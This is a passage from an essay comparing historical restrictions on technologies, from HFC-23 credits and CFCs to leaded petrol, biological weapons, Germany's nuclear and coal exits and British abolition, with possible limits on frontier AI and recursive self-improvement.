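The Stanford lawyer Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could make almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, as from selling the refrigerant. He put the value of the credits up to 2012 at about €4.7 billion and the cost of destroying the gas at less than €100 million, so buyers were paying about 47 times what the work cost.

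The scheme's designers had foreseen part of the problem. They gave credits only to plants that had been operating in the early 2000s, and they limited how much output and waste counted. Below those limits, plants still had an incentive to produce more HFC-23. In 2011 the researcher Lambert Schneider reported that some plants had produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it and more when they could. He and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants in a related scheme had raised their waste to unprecedented levels after a rule change let them earn more.

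The extra gas did little harm if the plant burned it, but each credit the plant earned for doing so allowed the buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide. When the plant had made the gas in order to destroy it, no emissions had been cut to offset that tonne. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013.

The credits had paid for several years of destruction, but many plants then had much less reason to burn the gas. In 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy it at their own expense, and the Kigali Amendment now requires destruction as far as practicable. Yet scientists measuring the air found that emissions reached a record in 2018, when China and India were reporting that they had nearly eliminated theirs. In November 2026 governments were still discussing the gap between reported and observed emissions and, according to the Ozone Secretariat,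 asked for more scientific analysis.

### Paying for less of the hazard

Inspectors at an HCFC-22 plant could accurately measure how much HFC-23 it burned, but not how much it would have produced without the payments. A sound payment must be based on a measure that the recipient cannot improve by first making the problem worse. The fur seal treaty used a fixed share as its measure, while the Multilateral Fund had to develop one as it went along.

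Under the ozone treaty, developing countries could increase their use of CFCs until 1999, when their use would be frozen at its 1995 to 1997 average. A country that used more in those years could use more afterwards, and could expect the fund to pay for converting the extra factories. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules as written allowed this, but the fund's committee refused. It had already ruled out grants for plants built after August 1995, and it later required countries to show that their total use of a chemical was falling before it would fund closing or converting a plant.

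No sensible investor would build a $100 million plant that will earn only $80 million before a ban closes it. If the investor expects the government to refund half the cost, the plant returns $130 million and becomes worth building. Refusing to pay for plants built after a cut-off date removes this incentive, if the date comes before investors can act on the prospect of payment. The fund's cut-off date came five years after the London bargain. By 1999 China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons, and DeSombre warned that growing production gave developing countries more power to demand money. Anyone who proposed paying AI companies for restraint would also have to decide how early to set the cut-off date.

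The German court set a similar cutoff for reactors. It protected investments that companies had made while the law encouraged them, but only up to the day in March 2011 when the government announced a moratorium. Such a rule does not reward investors who rush to build after a restriction has become likely. It also reassures those who invested in good faith and might otherwise fight any restriction for fear of losing everything.

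Verification has to continue after the money has been spent. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air; factory visits and government reports had not revealed it. The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million, about 0.2 per cent of the grants it has approved since 1991, for three pilot projects in regional atmospheric monitoring.

### Who receives the money, and who pays it

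A company's owners and its workers can lose different things when a product disappears. Germany's nuclear settlement compensated companies for electricity they could not sell. The 1911 treaty gave sealskins to the Canadian and Japanese governments, which did not have to share the proceeds with the schooner crews. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, Parliament compensated the slaveholders and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Paying owners secures the consent of those who can sue or lobby most effectively, but does nothing for workers who expect to lose their jobs.

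Germany's coal exit included money for workers and coal regions as well as companies. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes a payment that covers forgone profits and the cost of helping employees into new work. The government also promised up to €40 billion for the coal regions through 2038, and payments to older workers who lose their jobs before they can retire. The regional funds are more than nine times the compensation for the two companies, and may have mattered as much to the politics of the exit because miners and other people in their towns vote.

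Compensation also conflicts with the principle that polluters should pay for the damage they do. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Multilateral Fund, because the countries that paid had caused most of the harm and the recipients had caused little. Some of the money also returned to the donors, because recipients used it to buy equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in rich countries. The objection does apply to the HFC-23 credits, whose buyers paid chemical companies many times what it cost those companies to burn their own waste. An order to burn it, like the one India later issued, would have cost the public almost nothing.

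The German payments fall in between. Taxpayers compensated companies for giving up reactors and power stations that parliament considered harmful, but earlier governments had licensed those plants and, in 2010, encouraged the nuclear companies to invest more. The environment minister, Svenja Schulze, defended the nuclear settlement as costing far less than the companies had originally demanded.

A government can often make beneficiaries pay instead. In 1990 the United States began to tax ozone-depleting chemicals at a base rate of $1.37 a pound, with higher rates for the more destructive ones. The base rate reached $5.35 by 1995. By the middle of the decade the tax had roughly tripled the price of many of these chemicals, which made substitutes competitive. It also made smuggling profitable, and in some American ports illegal CFCs were second only to narcotics in value. But the United States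 could not tax a factory in India or China, and its trade restrictions had failed to bring either country into the treaty. The case for paying beneficiaries was strongest in those countries, because nobody had the authority to impose a rule on them.

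## Do these precedents reach technologies that whole economies depend on?

Most of the restrictions described so far fell on marginal goods. DuPont carried on much as before without CFCs, and so did the American government without biological weapons. A critic can object that these cases show only that people will make small sacrifices, not that they will accept limits on a central technology, meaning one on which much of an economy's output or a state's power depends. If frontier AI is central, or soon will be, its beneficiaries have far more to lose than DuPont had, and DuPont's reasons for accepting restriction might not persuade them.

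### How small the restricted goods were

DuPont was frank about how little CFCs mattered to it. Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of the company's strategy, quotes its 1992 environmental report, in which DuPont wrote that ending production would have "no meaningful impact" on its financial results. The other goods were small too:

| Good or technology | Amount | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's CFCs, 1987 | About $600 million in sales | 2 per cent of DuPont's sales |
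| Supersonic airliner, year to June 1971 | $290 million requested, $134 million in the Senate's March vote | 0.14 or 0.06 per cent of federal spending (about $210 billion) |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | $36.4 million a year | About 0.05 per cent of defence spending (about $80 billion) |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | About 0.6 per cent of world output |
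| Anthropic's sales, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | Its whole business |
| OpenAI's sales, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Its whole business |

The capital spending figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which added up the guidance that the four companies gave investors in October. Their third-quarter spending was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which implies world sales of some $2.4 billion. The four companies are spending about 300 times that amount in a year, or roughly 100 times after inflation.

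The rows of the table measure different things. Sales show what customers pay for a product, and a budget shows what a government spends on it, but neither shows how much worse off people would be without it. Biological weapons were cheap, and Matthew Meselson thought that was what made them dangerous. DuPont's CFC sales also understated what depended on them, because the economy relied on refrigeration, though not on that particular gas.

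Capital spending reflects expected future sales, not current ones, and the four companies' totals include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. The AI figures also can't simply be added together. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Some of that money will pay for data centres that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are building, so a sum would count it twice. The two AI companies have also historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which relies on an unnamed source for the OpenAI figure.

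With those cautions, the table supports part of the objection. A ban on CFCs threatened 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, while a ban on frontier models would threaten nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI earn. But at the third quarter's pace, the two companies' sales would come to about $108 billion a year, only 0.09 per cent of the $118 trillion world output given in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Growth is also uneven, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not changed in two months. Frontier AI is central to the economy mainly in what investors and governments expect of it.

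### Why size should matter

The threshold given by the formula in the first section does not depend on the size of the sums at stake. In the first example, the firm earned 100 with no new rule, 60 under the rule on offer and 20 under a harsher one. The threshold would still be 50 per cent if every figure were a thousand times larger.

A firm with more at stake can better afford to fight. Suppose the chance of the harsher rule is 60 per cent. Refusal is then worth 52 to the firm, so it accepts the 60. If a lobbying campaign costing 5 would cut that chance to 40 per cent, refusal would be worth 68, or 63 after paying for the campaign, and the firm would fight. A firm with a tenth as much at stake would pay the same for lobbying, so refusal would be worth only 1.8 to it, against 6 for accepting.

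A company with a lot to lose may refuse to consent to a restriction, and whether the government can then impose it depends partly on how much the country would lose. The American government could overrule Ethyl, which never consented to losing its lead additive business, because the economy could do without the additive. A government that depends on a technology for taxes, jobs and military power would hesitate to do the same, and companies would know it.

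The country's stake in AI is growing. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, less than a tenth of what DuPont once earned from CFCs in a year. Restricting frontier AI would have cost its makers much less then than it would now, and if spending keeps rising it will cost them more in a few years. The companies would also find it harder to pull back now. Chittum (2026) notes in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in it, went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Companies that have sunk money into data centres have the same reason to oppose a ban as refrigeration makers had to oppose the return of CFCs.

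### Slavery and the price of abolition

Britain accepted a much larger economic loss when it abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Slavery was an economic interest rather than a technology, and it was a wrong in itself, so the comparison can show only how large a loss a state will accept.

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes what was at stake. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Great Britain's national income. That 4 per cent is a larger share than frontier AI now has of any measure in the table except the AI companies' own accounts.

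In 1807 Parliament outvoted the slave traders and abolished their trade without compensating them. When it abolished slavery in 1833, it granted the owners of enslaved people £20 million, about 40 per cent of annual government spending. It also made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838. The £20 million was a side payment, because it was part of the abolition law and the owners had enough allies in Parliament to obstruct a law without compensation.

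Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolishing it served British capitalism. If he was right, abolition resembles the end of CFCs, which were also a poor business by the time their makers gave them up. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the sugar economy was thriving when Parliament acted. Kaufmann and Pape consider Williams's decline thesis discredited, noting that sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805.

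Williams's account fits 1833 better than 1807. In the 35 years after Britain left the slave trade, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The owners who received the £20 million were therefore a weaker interest group than the one Parliament had defeated in 1807, partly because of the loss of the slave trade.

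After 1807 the British navy spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave traders. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and this campaign cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 points of this. The largest items are the lost slave trade (0.55), lost exports to the West Indies (0.54), higher sugar prices (0.24) and lost sugar shipping (0.23). Their eight items add up to 1.95, which matches the total only if the owners' compensation and the lost customs revenue are left out, presumably because these moved money around within Britain. Most of the estimate is trade that never took place, so it is too high if the ships and capital were put to other uses. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign.

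The same share of world output today would be about $2.1 trillion a year, nearly three times what the four technology companies are spending. So a state did accept a loss on that scale for sixty years. But Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because it was the most expensive of its kind. By comparison, rich countries' untied aid, which recipients may spend wherever they like, averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

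Kaufmann and Pape credit domestic politics for Britain's persistence, which money does not explain. The core of the abolitionist movement were Protestants outside the established church who saw the slave trade as part of a corrupt society they wanted to reform. At several points the main parliamentary factions needed their support. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the dominant reason for supporting the patrols. Most of those who carried abolition were not the people who profited most from slavery, but they did pay for abolition in taxes and higher sugar prices.

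Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade did not end it, because slavers sailed under other flags. They took 771,000 people to the Americas in the 1790s, and still took an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. The trade ended after Britain had bribed some governments and coerced others, including Brazil, with which it fought a short war in 1850. If one country restricted AI, getting others to follow would probably also take payment and coercion, and enforcement would be harder because navies cannot search data centres as they searched slave ships.

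### Machines and fossil fuels

Britain also tried to keep a central technology to itself. From the 1780s it banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, rely on the historian David Jeremy for this account and conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of industry.

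The episode is good evidence that valuable knowledge leaks. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because Britain kept using the machines at home and wanted only to stop foreigners from competing, not to restrict a hazard. The foreign buyers had no reason to cooperate, whereas countries that fear the same danger have at least some reason to.

Fossil fuels are the clearest modern example of a hazardous technology on which economies depend. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. More than thirty years later, fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy, and no United Nations climate summit had agreed on a text calling for a transition away from them until 2023. Rich countries, by contrast, ended CFC production within nine years of the ozone treaty's signing.

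Individual countries have moved faster where they had substitutes for coal. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024, having replaced coal mainly with gas and wind. Germany, which gave up nuclear power first, has allowed itself until 2038 to stop burning coal for power and is compensating its lignite companies. These examples suggest that restricting a technology takes longer when an economy depends on it heavily, but is still possible, and that substitutes matter even more in such cases.

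### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument

A stronger form of the objection is that nobody has ever held back for long a technology that promised very large gains in output. Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, make a more careful version of this argument. They ask whether regulation could prevent "explosive growth", which they define as the world economy growing by more than 30 per cent a year.

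Erdil and Besiroglu first consider how large the gain could be. Companies cannot manufacture human workers, but they could manufacture AI systems that do the same jobs and reinvest the proceeds in more of them. Suppose that a 1 per cent increase in capital, including these AI workers, raises output by β per cent, and that a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by r per cent. If β + r is greater than 1, growth accelerates, because increasing both capital and research effort by a given percentage eventually raises output by a larger percentage. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 from earlier research, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If β is 1, doubling capital and research effort would eventually multiply output by about 2.5.

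They infer from the size of the gain that governments will want AI. It could also bring an overwhelming military advantage, so they expect governments to coordinate on it about as well as on nuclear arms, which have spread despite treaties. They think nuclear arms are a better comparison than nuclear power, which governments restricted more easily because the gains from it were smaller.

A rule that prevented explosive growth would also have to hold across most of the world for several decades, since a gap in coverage would let the growth happen elsewhere. Enforcement would get harder over time. The largest training runs now use so much computing power that regulators can find them, and Erdil and Besiroglu think limits on runs above about 10²⁷ operations could be enforceable for some time. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates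 for computer vision, in which the computing needed halves every 16 months or every 9 months. Over six years, the slower rate would cut a run of 10²⁷ operations to about 4 × 10²⁵ and the faster one to about 4 × 10²⁴, so a limit that caught the first developer would miss those who repeated the work later. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that enforcement could eventually require surveillance of a kind no state has attempted.

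The last part of their argument is historical, and they call the record "sparse" because few if any earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold. The closest comparisons they find are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and they see no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay either. They think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they do not rule it out, and they put the chance of such growth by the end of the century at about even.

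### Few cases, and what counts as delay

The historical step of the argument is the weakest. There are so few comparable technologies that the absence of successful restrictions is little evidence of how often one would succeed. Nobody tried to stop the steam engine worldwide on safety grounds. A technology that people abandoned early would also be missing from the record, because nobody would have seen how much it could raise output.

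Large gains may even make regulation more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that governments will act when people see machines that can think and talk getting rapidly cheaper, and fear for their jobs. They put the chance that human regulation delays AI capable of nearly all work until after 2043 at 30 per cent, if the technology is otherwise on course. This figure is a judgement, and their overall forecast multiplies ten such judgements, which they admit almost guarantees a low result. Sanders also worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the paper. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves allow that a large and visible failure of an AI system could scare people into action.

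Their conclusion also concerns a very demanding kind of restriction. By their test, a rule that delays explosive growth by five years and then collapses has failed, though it has succeeded for someone who needs those five years to learn how to make the systems safe. Suppose the world economy stands at 100 and would grow by 30 per cent a year with advanced AI, against 3 per cent without it. After five years it would be at 371 without the rule and 116 with it. If the rule then ended, the economy would reach 371 about four and a half years later than it would have without the rule. The loss is large but temporary, and there is no loss overall if the delay prevents a disaster.

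The same example shows why a delay would be hard to keep up. By the fifth year the rule would cost more than twice the economy's actual output, and every government would know what it could gain by leaving first. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about incentives therefore holds even if their reading of history is too confident, and it applies most strongly to broad, long-lasting restrictions.

### Restricting only the most dangerous part

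Governments have often restricted one part of a central technology and left the rest alone, as they did with lead in petrol, CFCs in refrigerators and methane leaks from gas wells. The beneficiaries lose only the part that the rule forbids, so the size of the whole technology is a poor guide to what such rules cost.

The narrowest restriction on AI would probably be one on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with people doing less and less of the work. Some of the companies have raised the idea of slowing it. Under such a rule they could keep selling their existing models, and people could still build new ones with AI as a tool. The data centres would still have customers. According to Chittum, Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand exceeded supply.

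Erdil and Besiroglu's own models suggest that the economy could keep much of the gain. In one, which assumes no technological progress, computing equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000 a year and AI running on it can already do a worker's job. The economy can then grow by over 30 per cent a year by investing a fifth of its output in more machines and more AI workers. They caution that the result depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, and that such growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research. A rule against recursive self-improvement would still let AI help with research on medicines, materials or energy, but it might prevent AI from becoming good enough to do every worker's job in the first place.

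In the formula, a narrow rule leaves the company with more than a broad one. Suppose a company expects to earn 100 if nothing changes and 20 under the harshest rule it fears. If it would earn 40 under a halt to all new frontier models, it accepts the halt only when the harshest rule is more than 75 per cent likely. If it would earn 85 under a limit on recursive self-improvement alone, that threshold falls to about 19 per cent. But if it expects rivals to break the limit and overtake it, it might expect to earn only 50, which raises the threshold to about 63 per cent. Britain's sugar colonies lost their market to competitors who kept importing enslaved people, and an AI company that stopped alone would similarly expect to lose its customers.

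Inspectors must also be able to tell when a narrow rule has been broken. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. A ban on using AI to write the software behind AI would therefore forbid what Anthropic does every day. If the ban applied only when people had stopped directing the work, inspectors would have to judge how closely people were supervising it. A chemist can measure the lead in a litre of petrol, but judging supervision is closer to judging the motive behind biological research, which outsiders have found very hard to do.

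The cost of the narrow rule depends on how much of AI's expected value comes from recursive self-improvement, which the rule forbids. Refiners could replace lead cheaply, but nobody knows what giving up recursive self-improvement would cost, and investors may be counting on it. Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion equal about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. If those sums make sense only when AI systems take over much of the work of improving themselves, the rule is not a small sacrifice for the companies, and the objection from size applies to it too. If selling better versions of today's products is enough to justify those sums, the rule would cost much less, and cases like lead and CFCs are a closer guide.

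## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The restrictions on leaded petrol and CFCs are among the most often cited successes, and several factors favoured each of them at once. Comparing them with the other cases helps to separate what a restriction needed from what only made it easier.

| Case | Substitute | Split industry | Defecting leader | Threatened rule | Payment | Verification | Size of the loss | Outcome |
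|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | In the laboratory | Yes | DuPont | Deep American cuts, trade limits | To poorer countries | Production and trade data, air sampling | 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue | Support from DuPont, acquiescence in Europe |
| Methyl bromide | For most uses, but not from its producers | No | None | Weak, because of exemptions | Extra time | Reported tonnes | Fell on a few producers and growers | Defeat, after long delays |
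| HFCs (US) | Patented HFOs | Yes | Honeywell, DuPont | State laws | None | Supply quotas | A gain for patent holders | Support, though some deadlines slipped in 2026 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | For refiners, but not for Ethyl | Yes | General Motors | Limits on car exhaust and lead | None | Lead content, refiners' reports | 40 per cent of Ethyl's revenue | Support from carmakers, acquiescence by most refiners, defeat of Ethyl |
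| Supersonic airliner | Ordinary jets | Hardly | None | None | After the vote | Not needed | About 6,400 jobs in Seattle and at General Electric | Defeat |
| US biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Agencies disagreed | The United States | A treaty covering chemicals too | None | None | 0.05 per cent of defence spending | Support from Nixon, defeat of the Joint Chiefs |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | No sign of it | None | None | None | None | Tens of thousands of jobs | Breach |
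| German nuclear exit | Other power stations | No | None | Law already passed | €2.43 billion, after the law | Easy | All remaining reactors | Defeat, then settlement |
| German lignite exit | Other power stations | No | None at first | Coal law, carbon prices | €4.35 billion, agreed before closure | Easy | All remaining lignite plants | Acquiescence |

Seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 128 combinations, so the table's nine rows are too few to measure how much each condition contributed. But a single case can still show that a condition was not always needed, if the restriction succeeded without it, or that it was not enough, if the restriction failed with it.

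### Substitutes

The beneficiaries that supported restriction all had a substitute for what they gave up. DuPont expected to sell HFC-134a, Honeywell had its HFO patents, General Motors could build cars for unleaded petrol, and Nixon had nuclear weapons. The makers of methyl bromide and of lead additives had nothing comparable, and they resisted throughout. DuPont asked the EPA to scrap the lead rules in 1982 but supported limits on CFCs in 1986.

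Governments could restrict a product even when its makers had no substitute, as happened to Ethyl. Having a substitute was also not enough by itself to make a country or company accept a restriction. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program although it had nuclear weapons, and DuPont let its research on CFC replacements lapse from 1981 to 1985.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, gives the usual account of the Montreal Protocol, in which identifiable alternatives to CFCs were one of the conditions that made cooperation work. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, argues that the treaty itself prompted much of the work on alternatives. The paper's 2021 version reports that, after governments signed the treaty, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles on them by 500 per cent,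 relative to molecules with similar uses but no connection with ozone.

Patents and articles measure research effort, and DuPont had identified HFC-134a eleven years before the treaty. Still, Dugoua's result fits the rise in DuPont's research spending after the signing. Game theorists predict that countries sign such agreements only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua's evidence suggests that a modest first agreement can make compliance cheaper and so allow a stricter second one. This fits Pielke's view that regulation and technology advanced together.

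### Split industries and defecting leaders

In the disputes over CFCs, HFCs and leaded petrol, a large company supported restriction while others fought it. Governments acted without such a split in both German exits and in the vote on the supersonic airliner. A split also did not guarantee success. The Trump Administration repealed methane rules that ExxonMobil had supported, and in 2026 the EPA relaxed its HFC deadlines although many manufacturers wanted to keep them.

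The effect of a leader's defection is hard to isolate, because firms and states tend to defect when they have little to lose. General Motors had already sold its share of Ethyl, and biological weapons were a tiny part of American military power. The best evidence that defection itself matters is DuPont's promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, after which other governments could no longer call a complete phase-out impossible. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 probably helped bring about a treaty, but it did not change what Soviet laboratories did. Setting an example may work best when others can see who follows it.

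### Threats and payments

DuPont feared American cuts to CFCs, the Nixon administration wanted to avoid a treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and the German lignite companies knew that a law would close their plants in any case. Honeywell and General Motors supported rules without such pressure because they expected to gain from them.

Threats did not persuade Ethyl, which had no better alternative to accept, or at first ICI, which could have gained from the rule that DuPont feared. They also had little effect when the government seemed unlikely to act, as with DuPont in 1981 and the American growers who used methyl bromide.

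Payment mattered most where nobody could force those who profited to accept restrictions. India and China joined the ozone treaty after rich countries promised money, and Japan and Canada gave up sealing at sea for a share of the skins. The United States paid neither DuPont nor General Motors. Payment could also make things worse, as when credits for destroying HFC-23 rewarded factories for producing more of it.

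In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues found that more than half of the countries that have pledged to give up coal power compensate those who lose from the phase-out, and that countries with more ambitious pledges pay more. This does not prove that compensation made the more ambitious pledges possible, since closing a plant sooner costs its owner more and so increases the compensation. The compensation totals more than $200 billion worldwide, about 45 times what the Multilateral Fund has approved for protecting the ozone layer, and only a small share goes directly to workers.

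### Verification and the size of the loss

The one outright breach in the table happened under a treaty with no inspectors. But the United States could give up its biological arsenal without inspecting anyone, because it still had nuclear weapons. Verification matters most to a beneficiary whose loss depends on what its rivals do. It does not prevent every breach, as illegal CFC-11 production in China showed, though air sampling exposed that one. The record probably makes rules without verification look more effective than they were, since undetected breaches are not counted.

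None of the beneficiaries in the table that consented took a large uncompensated loss. DuPont lost little, and the lignite companies received compensation. Ethyl, which stood to lose far more than DuPont, never agreed. But a small total loss did not ensure consent. Growers who used methyl bromide fought hard over a cost that was trivial for the country but not for them.

No single condition was needed for a restriction to succeed, but the beneficiaries in the table consented only when they gained outright from the rule, or when they faced a threat and also had a substitute or a payment. The Soviet Union, which had a substitute but faced no threat, cheated. Ethyl fought its restriction when it faced a threat and had no substitute. This pattern is easy to find once the outcomes are known, and nine cases are too few to test it.

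### Conditions that governments made, and luck

Governments created some of these conditions on purpose. EPA officials made an American CFC rule look likely, and the treaty's negotiators designed its trade limits to make staying out costly. Donors set up the Multilateral Fund, and the promise of a protected market encouraged companies to develop substitutes. Congress turned carmakers against leaded petrol as a side effect of exhaust limits meant to reduce smog.

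Other conditions were accidents. Lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl before it needed unleaded fuel. CFCs had become a poor business by the 1980s, and the ozone hole appeared just when American regulation had stalled. Nuclear weapons made biological ones easier to give up, though nobody built them for that purpose. Accidents helped most when officials were ready to use them. When scientists reported the ozone hole, for example, the Vienna Convention already gave governments a forum to negotiate in.

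### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Most of the cases in the table are there because a restriction happened, which distorts the lessons they offer. For example, if governments tried to restrict 100 technologies and historians remembered every success but only one failure in ten, the remembered cases would overstate how often restriction succeeds.

| | Beneficiary has a substitute | No substitute |
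|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 60 |
| Successes | 20 | 10 |
| Failures | 20 | 50 |
| Failures that historians remember | 2 | 5 |
| True success rate | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Success rate among remembered cases | 91 per cent | 67 per cent |

The remembered cases make restriction look far easier than it was. They also make having a substitute look less important, because a substitute tripled the true success rate but raises the rate among remembered cases by only about a third.

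*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the technology governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that another bias works the other way, leading people to underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties more readily than proposed technologies that nobody built. Governments may also have considered and dropped other technologies without leaving a public record. In hindsight, people tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never workable, even when fear of its risks helped to stop it.

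Maas's examples include radiological weapons, which three countries abandoned, and a ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed and nobody built. By his count, governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. He has also compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. The list proves little until someone establishes why each project ended. Maas's essay includes technologies that stopped because of cost or bureaucratic quarrels, and mechanised sawmills that English investors avoided because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Such cases show that technologies can stall, but not that anyone gave up a profitable one because it was dangerous.

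*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) suggests choosing comparisons by who was developing a technology, what they hoped to gain and why others wanted it restrained. By that standard, electricity and the printing press are poor guides to restraining AI, because individual inventors developed them, whereas a few very large companies are building frontier models. The method still depends on judgement. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests, so his estimate that protest raised the chance of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30 percentage points is a rough guess.

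### The AI Impacts project

The research group AI Impacts has searched more systematically for less famous cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching published work, then record how much value each actor gave up and what caused the restraint. This definition is stricter than the one behind the table, and DuPont might not meet it because the company hoped to profit from the alternative. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and biological weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

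Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, completed three studies in March 2023. The first concerned spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year. Until 2006 a taboo held publication to one or two papers a year. Then an eminent scientist, Paul Crutzen, broke it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, and neither of two outdoor experiments planned after 2010 went ahead. Harrison thinks a letter from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council probably stopped one of them. The other also ran into a conflict of interest over a patent. Governments now say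 they know too little about the risks to proceed, but the experiments that might reduce this uncertainty are not being done.

The second study looked at nuclear power. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and AI Impacts blames increasingly strict regulation, especially rules that changed during construction. It estimates what the country gave up by assuming South Korean building costs, a quarter of the American level. Construction makes up about 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear power, so the price would fall from $150 a megawatt-hour to $60, which the study assumes is $20 cheaper than coal. Replacing coal in a fifth of American electricity generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would then save $16 billion a year and perhaps 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas would save little money, though, and by 2022 gas had already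 taken over much of coal's share, so part of the temptation to build reactors had disappeared for reasons other than restraint.

The third study covered human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that such trials could have tested the Covid vaccines in two months instead of four. It divides an estimated American pandemic cost of $10 trillion to $22 trillion evenly over 25 months, which makes two months worth $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. This assumes that faster trials would have shortened the pandemic by two months, although factories might not have been ready. The study classes challenge trials as a temptation only partly resisted, because researchers have run them for dozens of diseases. They remain rare, at about 30 new ones a year, or 2 per cent of infectious-disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.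 Researchers infected volunteers with Covid only after several vaccines had won approval. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that those trials did not directly inform vaccine development, which critics hold against them.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three studies. Social norms can deter companies and governments, particularly when law backs them. Scientists have the most influence when a technology is new. Limiting a technology's use slows its improvement, because people learn to improve it by building it. Regulators resist pressure when they would be blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, as with the boards that review medical research.

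Heninger also argues, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, that regulation can stop one field while the rest of society carries on as before. A reader objected that his examples left out bans that had failed, and suggested that the failures tended to involve things people could make cheaply and in secret. The same selection problem affects the three AI Impacts studies, because their researchers looked for cases of restraint.

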